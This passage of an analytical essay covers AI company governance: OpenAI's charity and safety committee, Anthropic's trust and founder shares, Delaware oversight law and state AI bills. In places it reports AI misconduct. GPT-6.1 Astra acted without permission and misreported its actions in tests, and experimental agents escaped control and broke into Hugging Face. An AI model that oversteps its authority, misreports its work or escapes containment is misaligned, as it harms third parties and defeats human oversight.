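At first, Kolter was the only member of the charity's board who did not also sit on the company's board. Critics told KPBS (2025) that the company could end up making the decisions. The charity can dismiss the company's directors, but that power is a weak check if the charity's directors would have to dismiss themselves.

The objection to overlapping boards is weaker on safety, where directors of both boards must consider the mission and ignore profit. The conflict is sharper over a partnership or a share sale, when the same person may weigh shareholders' interests as a director of the company but must put the mission first as a director of the charity. Overlap also gives the charity's directors a better chance of knowing what the company is doing than the board of 2023 had.

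Directors bound by a legal duty can still have financial interests. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the settlement's first year, describes a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares. Taylor, the chair, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. The settlement requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Directors with such interests have more to lose if they delay a product, though none of this shows that a director put profit ahead of safety. An attorney general would find it hard to prove their motives.

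The settlement gave the charity a year to find a second director with no seat on the company's board. Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met that condition about six weeks before the deadline. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July, so two of the charity's 11 directors now have no seat on the company's board. The report card correctly calls this the bare minimum, though Christiano does have the safety expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for in a new director.

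Because two directors cannot outvote nine, the charity is unlikely to replace the company's directors over a disagreement about the mission while that balance holds. The committee is the more promising safeguard because its chair must come from outside the company's board, though the settlement doesn't require this of its other members.

### The withheld model

Kolter's testimony about the two delays the committee requested is still the best evidence that the committee acts. OpenAI's decision on Astra 6.1 received far more attention but is much weaker evidence.

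On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. In tests it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or misreported its actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It was also more persistent on difficult tasks than earlier models, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

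Mint credits OpenAI's safety team with finding the problems. Jain also explained the decision in Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), and neither account mentions the committee. The committee may have pressed for the decision in private, or the staff may have acted before it needed to. Either way, management announced the decision as its own. The committee's power matters most when it opposes a release that management wants, and the Astra decision doesn't show how such a dispute would end.

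A bigger weakness may be that the strongest measure named in the settlement, halting a release, comes too late to prevent harm during testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. The committee also oversees development and can require safeguards there, but OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, so the committee could hardly have stopped it.

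### California goes to court

EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta on 6 May 2026 to revisit the settlement. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition did so because testimony in *Musk v. Altman* was producing new evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission for profit. ArcaMax reports that the coalition cited the case in a letter asking Bonta's office to investigate. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so the attorneys general were now the obvious people to pursue the matter.

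On 16 November that year, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office relies on the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California could bring either claim against a company that had never been a charity. Neither claim depends on the 2025 settlement, and the complaint's introduction does not mention it.

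Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tested its models and that it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He says the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, these are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major developer had identified. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since. No court has ruled on the allegations.

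Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). His office told the Los Angeles Times that the scale of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. If that is accurate, the state's right under the settlement to meet executives quarterly, which is much weaker than a right to inspect records, did not give it the information it needed.

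Suing under ordinary business law has practical advantages. To enforce the mission-only rule, Bonta would have to show that directors had weighed profit in a safety decision, and most of the evidence would be inside OpenAI. An unfair competition claim can rest on what the company told the public and what its agents then did. It also carries set remedies, and Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

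He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the Foundation and the company would together owe $400,000. The other remedies therefore matter far more, unless the court counts violations differently. The Foundation would pay any penalty out of the charitable assets that Bonta is responsible for protecting.

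## Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and later gave the power to choose directors to a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic. After OpenAI's board fired Altman, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it split shareholders' usual powers between the trust, which elects most of the board, and the founders, who control nearly every other vote.

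### A trust with one share

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust's special stock, known as Class T, at first let it elect one of five directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), that number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company met fundraising targets. The board now has seven seats, and the trust's share has grown to four of them.

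The company must also warn the trustees before it takes certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter in force before the listing: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares.

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Most trusts benefit particular people, who can sue trustees for neglecting them. Who can hold Anthropic's trustees to their goal depends largely on the trust agreement, which the company had not published by early October 2026.

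The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though the founders helped choose the first trustees. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four people held seats when Anthropic filed to go public. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees had served less than six months when the shares began trading.

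Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees, but none of these four made a career in it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. The company says it designed the arrangements to "minimize" their exposure to its financial performance, so some exposure could remain. A trustee whose pension is in an index fund could presumably own a little of Anthropic indirectly, though such a small stake would hardly sway them.

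In 2026 the trust was slow to use its main power. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April, and the trust had then chosen four of the seven directors. Jay Kreps, another of the four, resigned in May, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October. For at least four months, then, the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to choose, and the board had three directors from the trust and three from other shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

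The trust's power has no expiry date, but stockholders can change it. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called the arrangement experimental and described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders alter the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained seats. The charter that loops examined has no such override. It allows Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders agree. From this, loops infers that any override must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

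### The founders' share

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The first confidential draft gave the founders no special share. Anthropic added one in a later draft, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The table shows the five classes of stock in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

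| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders as individuals | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
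| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to cast the single Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore decide a general shareholder vote. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shares. On a yes-or-no question, seven founders can fail to form a majority only if someone abstains, but once one founder leaves, the remaining six could tie.

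New stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% of the votes, and they keep it even if they give their shares away. The revised prospectus lists founder holdings that total about 1.7 billion shares, including some options and proxies, or roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and the same majority of votes.

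The Class F share has no fixed end date, but it ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. The employees' Class E shares would expire with it, but the trust would still elect most of the board. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so each annual election could replace only about a third of them.

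The founders also have a say in whether the trust chooses a majority of Anthropic's board. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains how the board's seven seats are filled after the listing. The trust elects three directors outright, and other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, who would give it a majority, but that person cannot take or lose the seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent but exempts companies with a controlling holder, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

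According to thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that employee has pledged to charity. Anthropic's founders and staff could use their votes to achieve something similar to what OpenAI's staff, who had no vote, achieved in 2023 by threatening to leave.

### A dispute over a risky model

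Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help someone attack a power grid, and Anthropic's staff disagree about whether the model's safeguards are good enough.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, two executives decided whether to deploy a model: the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who administers the policy. They had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, but needed neither's approval. They also proposed changes to the policy. The board approved these changes after consulting the trust. That year, Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, who, like chief executive Dario Amodei, is one of the company's seven founders.

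The board could overrule management. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such a release. Directors might have to raise the matter themselves. Two of them, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, sit on a safety and risk committee and would be well placed to do so.

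Four votes would stop the release. If the trust's three directors opposed it and the shareholders' three supported it, the seventh director would decide.

If the seventh director sided with management, the trustees could replace their own three directors, but this would not help, since those three had already voted against the release. They could not remove the seventh without the nominating committee's consent. They also could not order a delay themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. At OpenAI, by contrast, a committee of the charity can halt a release directly.

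Shareholders do not vote on a release, so the founders' 50.1% would not be used to decide it. The founders would influence the decision through their executive jobs and the directors they elect. Public shareholders would have no part in it.

The structure protects a cautious management from its investors far better than it protects the public from a reckless management. If management wanted to hold back a profitable model and investors wanted it on sale, the investors would lose. They cannot elect a director or pass a resolution without the founders, and the directors don't have to put profit first. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in the filing that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

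### A takeover offer

If a large technology company instead offered twice the market price for Anthropic, the board would consider the offer first, because Delaware law requires directors to approve a merger before it goes to shareholders.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, compares this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Anthropic's directors could refuse an offer on such grounds because the company is a public benefit corporation. The trust would influence that decision through the directors it elected.

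If the board agreed to sell, the founders could use their 50.1% of the vote to approve a merger that all other shareholders opposed, or to block one that all the others wanted, unless another class of stock had a separate vote.

If the board refused an offer, the bidder could try to buy shares directly from investors. But even buying every Class A share would give it only 49.9% of the general vote and no power over the trust's directors. Anthropic acknowledges that the structure makes unwanted mergers and tender offers harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

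A bidder would have a better chance after the founders' share ended. It could buy enough stock to win the seats that ordinary shareholders fill, though the staggered terms would make this slow. The trust's directors would then be the main obstacle. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't share its mission acquires the Class T stock. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the MPower ruling suggests that courts will give them wide discretion.

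### The research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic changed its safety framework in 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about a model's risks. Version 3 dropped that commitment, according to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of Encode that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also objected to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he called weaker and which has no binding rules for models Anthropic uses only internally.

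Internal use matters particularly because of the threshold at which AI greatly speeds up AI research. Models could then improve faster than the company can study them, well before it decides whether to sell one.

Anthropic now publishes periodic reports on such risks. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. In it, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because the models had outgrown the best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, but the company did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports.

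METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found a related weakness in the previous report, from February. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked substantial acceleration short of full automation. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text in response to its comments.

In its November review of the August report, METR found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. Anthropic also gave METR access to internal data for a separate assessment, published on 5 November. In that assessment, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research.

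METR's estimate compared recent progress with an earlier period, whereas Anthropic's August report compared the company's research with what people could have done without AI. If AI caused most of a doubling but not all of it, Anthropic's claim of less than a doubling could be literally true. That would not address METR's criticism that the report as a whole made the acceleration look smaller than it was.

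On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended registration statement that it had met the threshold. The rule applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It is uncertain whether METR's findings prompted the announcement, since Anthropic gave a different basis for it. The shares began trading nine days after the announcement.

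The most visible check in this episode came from METR, which has no vote at Anthropic and no legal power over it. METR saw the internal data only because Anthropic allowed it to. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore largely have to trust METR's estimate. Trustees who thought the company should slow down could have advised it to, but they could not have compelled it without the directors, and Anthropic's framework no longer committed the company to stopping unilaterally.

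The announcement carries more legal weight in a securities filing because investors can sue over misleading statements there. The risk of a lawsuit gives Anthropic a reason to describe the danger accurately, but not to reduce it.

### Insulation from investors

Anthropic defends its founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. There is a good argument for protecting some decision-makers from market pressure. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly, and asks whether competition, including from less restricted Chinese models, will lead American companies to reconsider their safeguards. Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, Anthropic's cannot replace directors who accept those costs.

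Control by seven people is also less risky than control by one. Musk and Zuckerberg can each win a vote alone, whereas Amodei needs three colleagues to vote with him. The founders' pledges weaken their financial motive but do not remove it, because the fifth of their shares that each founder may keep would have been worth about $5 billion at the opening price.

The case against the design is that the founders answer mostly to one another, while the trust meant to check them has little record of doing so. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Shortly before the public filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. The trust's best-known decisions are appointments, which are little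 evidence of whether it would confront the founders.

Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms by listing things Anthropic had done for safety or the public interest, including supporting SB 53, filtering biological information aggressively, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and putting 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. Thezvi thinks Anthropic sacrificed a lot by doing these things. They are good evidence about the people now in charge, but weaker evidence for the structure, since the same people could have made the same choices without a trust. Amodei has also called for pacing, meaning deliberately slower gains in capability, but thezvi takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will do most of this only if the whole industry does.

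Anthropic wants its rules to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and it had already used such flexibility before the listing. A draft of the filing included the founders' share by late September 2026, while the trust's fourth board seat was vacant. The trustees may well have welcomed the share as protection for the mission. If they had opposed it, their three directors could at most have tied a board vote, and the outcome might then have depended on whether Amodei's interest in the share barred him from breaking the tie.

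## How boards of listed companies oversee AI

At most listed companies, the only body that can make a chief executive change course on AI is an ordinary board elected by shareholders. Few have anything like OpenAI's controlling charity or Anthropic's trust. If the board ignores a danger, shareholders can sue its members for breaching their oversight duty, which Delaware judges developed decades before anyone had to apply it to AI.

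### From Caremark to McDonald's

Caremark, a health care company, paid about $250 million in the 1990s after a federal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for not preventing this. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that they learn of serious legal problems. He also wrote that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable, and that few claims in corporate law would be harder to win.

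The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and set out two ways to prove a breach. A shareholder can show that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the shareholder must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job and were not merely careless.

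*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims more credible. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety at Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX. The directors' insurers then paid $237.5 million to settle.

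In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Officers normally have to watch only their own area, and must report serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. For AI, this covers the people most likely to hear of a problem first, such as a head of security or research. In March the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had known about the harassment but had responded with outside consultants, new policies and training. The court did not ask whether this was the best response.

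### Why most claims fail

A claim that directors failed in their oversight belongs to the company, so a shareholder normally has to ask the board to bring it. To skip that step, the shareholder must allege specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. The shareholder must do this before getting the emails and testimony that an ordinary lawsuit would produce. Shareholders can demand company records first, but since Delaware amended its law in 2025 they mostly get formal documents such as minutes and board papers. If the minutes never mention a danger, a judge may infer that the directors never discussed it.

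Judges also distinguish lawbreaking from business risk. In 2020 hackers used SolarWinds software to reach the company's customers. Shareholders alleged that the board had gone 26 months without discussing cybersecurity, yet the Court of Chancery dismissed their suit in 2022. The shareholders had not alleged that SolarWinds broke any law, and the board had assigned cybersecurity to committees. The court considered the oversight poor but saw no bad faith.

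### An agent breaks into another company

Suppose a listed developer is testing AI agents on hacking tasks. In March its head of security tells the board in writing that agents have twice got past the network restrictions, and recommends cutting the tests off from the internet. In July an agent breaks into an outside company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The developer compensates the victim, loses customers and pays for an investigation.

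If the minutes show that the directors read the warning and let the tests continue unchanged, a shareholder has a good argument that they consciously ignored it. If they ordered managers to disconnect the tests and the managers did it badly, the claim would probably fail, as it did against McDonald's directors. The head of security has met an officer's duty by reporting the problem, but a research chief who had kept the same information from the board might have breached that duty.

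Even if the directors did nothing, the developer's lawyers could argue that this was a business risk like the one at SolarWinds. Federal hacking law punishes intentional intrusion, and they would say nobody at the company intended one. The shareholder would have a stronger case by pointing to a specific legal duty that the board knew the company was breaching. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A safety law can therefore strengthen directors' oversight duty even if it doesn't mention directors.

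Any damages would go to the developer, since the claim belongs to it. The company that was hacked would have to sue separately.

### Which directors do the work

Delaware courts don't require a committee. A full board that discusses AI regularly and records its decisions could satisfy them as well as a specialised committee could, so the choice depends mostly on time and expertise. For the accounting firm EY, Henderson, Smith and Edgerton (2025) compared the options in *How Boards Can Enhance Technology Oversight to Unlock Potential*, using company filings and interviews with directors and executives at 18 companies.

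When the full board oversees AI, the people who set strategy also hear about the risks. One industrial company dissolved its technology committee for this reason. But full board meetings are short, and the approach works poorly if only one or two directors can follow a technical discussion. Lockheed Martin compromises by keeping the main responsibility with the full board and assigning parts of the subject to three committees.

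To oversee AI, companies most often choose the audit committee, which already oversees risk management and has a routine for questioning managers. Its members are also among the busiest directors; Alphabet's audit committee, for example, met 13 times in 2025. Adding AI to their work can overload them, and directors used to looking for risks may neglect what the company could gain from AI.

A **technology committee** has more time to examine how systems work. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reports that 17% of S&P 500 companies have one, up from 10% in 2018. Citigroup's committee reviews the bank's policies on generative AI. Such committees need more coordination with the rest of the board. They can also be hard to abolish, so one company gave its committee an end date.

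A **separate AI committee** makes it clearest who is responsible. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes close to this model, and the White House accord of September 2026 has its own requirement for a board committee. But AI affects security, staffing, products and accounts, which other committees already cover. A board can try the idea first. At one financial company, three directors met the chief information officer every month for a year before the board made their group a permanent committee.

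Under any of these arrangements, directors need to be able to tell good answers about AI from bad ones. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* of about 600 directors of US public companies, 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills. Yet only 27% considered specialised expertise very important in choosing the next director, while 81% said the same about fit with the board's culture.

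### What companies disclose

Several organisations have counted what companies say about AI in their annual reports and proxy statements, the documents they send to shareholders before a vote. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, by The Conference Board, a business research group, looked at risks and directors' expertise. ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investors on voting, looked at oversight. ISS published *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), and Wenger of Glass Lewis wrote *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) covered the largest companies.

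| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 companies | AI disclosed as a material risk | 12% in 2023, 83% in 2025 |
| The Conference Board | Directors of S&P 500 companies | Disclosed AI expertise | 1.5% in 2021, 2.7% in 2025 |
| ISS | 3,048 companies in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500 | Board-level oversight of AI | 245 companies, or 8%, in January 2026 |
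| Wenger | S&P 100 companies | Oversight by the full board or a committee | 54% in 2025 |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100 | At least one committee responsible for AI | 11% in 2024, 40% in 2025 |

The 8% and the 40% can both be right because the samples are so different. EY's 40% represents 32 very large companies, all of which could be among the 245 that ISS found. Most of the companies ISS examined are much smaller. According to *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), nearly half of the Russell 3000 have three or fewer board committees, typically only the required ones.

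A figure for the companies in between supports this explanation. Henderson, Smith and Edgerton found that 20% of S&P 500 companies, or about 100, listed AI among a committee's duties in 2025. If ISS counted the same 100, it found only about 145 among the roughly 2,500 smaller companies, or just under 6%. The definitions don't explain the gap, because ISS counted board-level oversight and EY counted only oversight assigned to a committee. That difference should, if anything, have raised the ISS figure.

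The two Conference Board figures measure different things, though people have also concluded from them that boards have recognised a risk they cannot understand. That conclusion may be right, but one expert on a board of 11 is only 9% of its directors. ISS found at least one director with AI skills at 16% of companies, and Henderson and Smith found that 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026.

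The rise in risk disclosure is weak evidence about boards. The Conference Board's earlier count, reported in CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025), treated robotics and other automation as AI. Lawyers also draft these disclosures defensively, as National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) points out, because a company that has warned investors of a risk is harder to sue if the harm occurs. A general warning that AI could cause harm would also do little to help a shareholder suing over oversight, since it doesn't show that the directors knew of a particular problem.

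Boards may also do more than they disclose. In the National Association of Corporate Directors' *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), more than 62% of directors said their full board set aside time for AI. But a disclosed committee may have done little. Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee, created in October 2025, met once that year.

After *Marchand*, the most useful fact would be how often managers report to the board about AI. EY found that only 9% of its sample, about seven companies, indicated how often. The others may have good reporting schedules, but shareholders would have to demand the minutes to find out.

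### What investors ask for and how they vote

In Glass Lewis's 2024 survey, 65% of US investors said every company should clearly disclose how its board oversees AI, and 49% wanted the responsibility written into a committee charter or similar document, according to Wenger. Particular proposals get much less support when investors vote on them. Glass Lewis's *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

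The table shows some of these votes. The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. A dash in the 2025 column means Alphabet shareholders did not vote on the proposal that year.

| Company and request | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 without insiders' shares (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.3% | 12.2% | 37.6% |
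| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | – | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: add AI to the audit committee's charter | – | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Amazon: report on climate targets and data centres | 20.1% | 18.4% | Not applicable |
| Meta: report on oversight of data used for AI | 9.9% | 10.2% | 32.9% |

The vote on Alphabet's audit committee is the hardest to reconcile with the survey. Almost half of the investors surveyed wanted AI included in a charter or similar document, but even excluding insiders' shares, only about a ninth of the votes supported this. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone has identified a clear problem, and that they may worry about overloading audit committees. The survey also counted all investors equally, whereas large funds have far more votes than small ones.

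Alphabet's board opposed the proposal partly by pointing to its new Risk and Compliance Committee. The company had agreed to create such a committee in 2025 when it settled a shareholder lawsuit over its compliance with antitrust law, so the lawsuit probably changed the board's structure more than any vote on AI did.

Shareholder proposals sometimes have an effect even when they lose the vote. In *Recent Developments for Directors*, Thompson, Halverstam and colleagues write that several AI proposals led companies to promise stronger oversight or reporting, though they name no examples. Such proposals are usually advisory, so they are useful mainly for starting a negotiation.

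Shareholders may soon find it harder to make proposals. A federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, lets qualifying shareholders require a company to include eligible proposals in its voting materials. For the 2026 season, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals out. Amazon moved to exclude seven proposals that year, and none reached a vote. In 2025, when the staff still ruled on such requests, four of the 12 proposals that Amazon tried to exclude went to a vote.

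On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish its shareholder proposal rule, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026). State law and each company's own rules would then decide whether the company had to include a shareholder's proposal in its proxy materials. Where it did not, shareholders would generally have to prepare and send out their own materials to win votes, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). A large fund could afford that more easily than the religious investors and small campaign groups that file many of the AI proposals.

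### The limit at Meta

Zuckerberg holds 61% of Meta's votes through special shares that carry ten votes each. His share of the votes cast is higher because some other shareholders don't vote. It was about 69% in 2026, judging by figures published by corpgov. A proposal he opposes can therefore get at most about 31% of the votes cast, even if every other voter supports it.

The proposal on AI data got about a third of that maximum. Support for giving every share one vote works out to 85.2% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's, well above the two thirds that his 61% alone would suggest. Outside shareholders also appear to have voted against the director John Elkann, who got an estimated 44.6% of their votes but kept his seat.

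Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, hold 52.7% of Alphabet's votes between them, so, like Anthropic's founders, they can outvote all other shareholders. The table's estimates for Alphabet exclude all the ten-vote shares, including some that belong to other people, and are based on the assumption that all of these shares were voted against the proposals. If any holder of these shares abstained or voted in favour, outside support was lower than the table shows.

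However, founder control does not explain why the AI proposals failed. At Meta, three of the ten shareholder proposals would have passed without Zuckerberg's votes, and none of them was about AI. Amazon has no ten-vote shares, and its best-supported AI proposal still got less than a fifth of the vote. The founders' votes do remove the threat behind a proposal. A board that sees support rise from 20% to 40% would ordinarily start to make concessions, but Meta's directors know that outside shareholders can neither pass the next proposal nor replace them.

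A founder cannot use his votes to defeat a lawsuit. Shareholders accused Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta leaders of failing to make the company comply with a 2012 Federal Trade Commission privacy order. The case reached trial in the Delaware Court of Chancery in July 2025, and the defendants settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg had to testify.

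## State AI safety laws and the attempt to override them

Congress had passed no safety law for frontier AI models by December 2026, so the American safety laws that could strengthen a shareholder's case against directors came from the states, first California and then New York and Illinois. AI companies and their investors tried to soften the state bills, and some also asked the federal government to override state AI laws altogether.

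### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco made the first serious attempt to pass a state AI safety law in 2024 with SB 1047. Three nonprofits sponsored the bill and backed it to the end, according to their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, now called Encode; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Wiener said he probably wouldn't have proposed the bill if Congress had acted, according to CalMatters (2024).

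The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor and report safety incidents within 72 hours. In early versions, a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance, and developers would have had to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could have sued a company over poor precautions even if nobody had been hurt.

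Four professors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that developers would not need a licence (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024).

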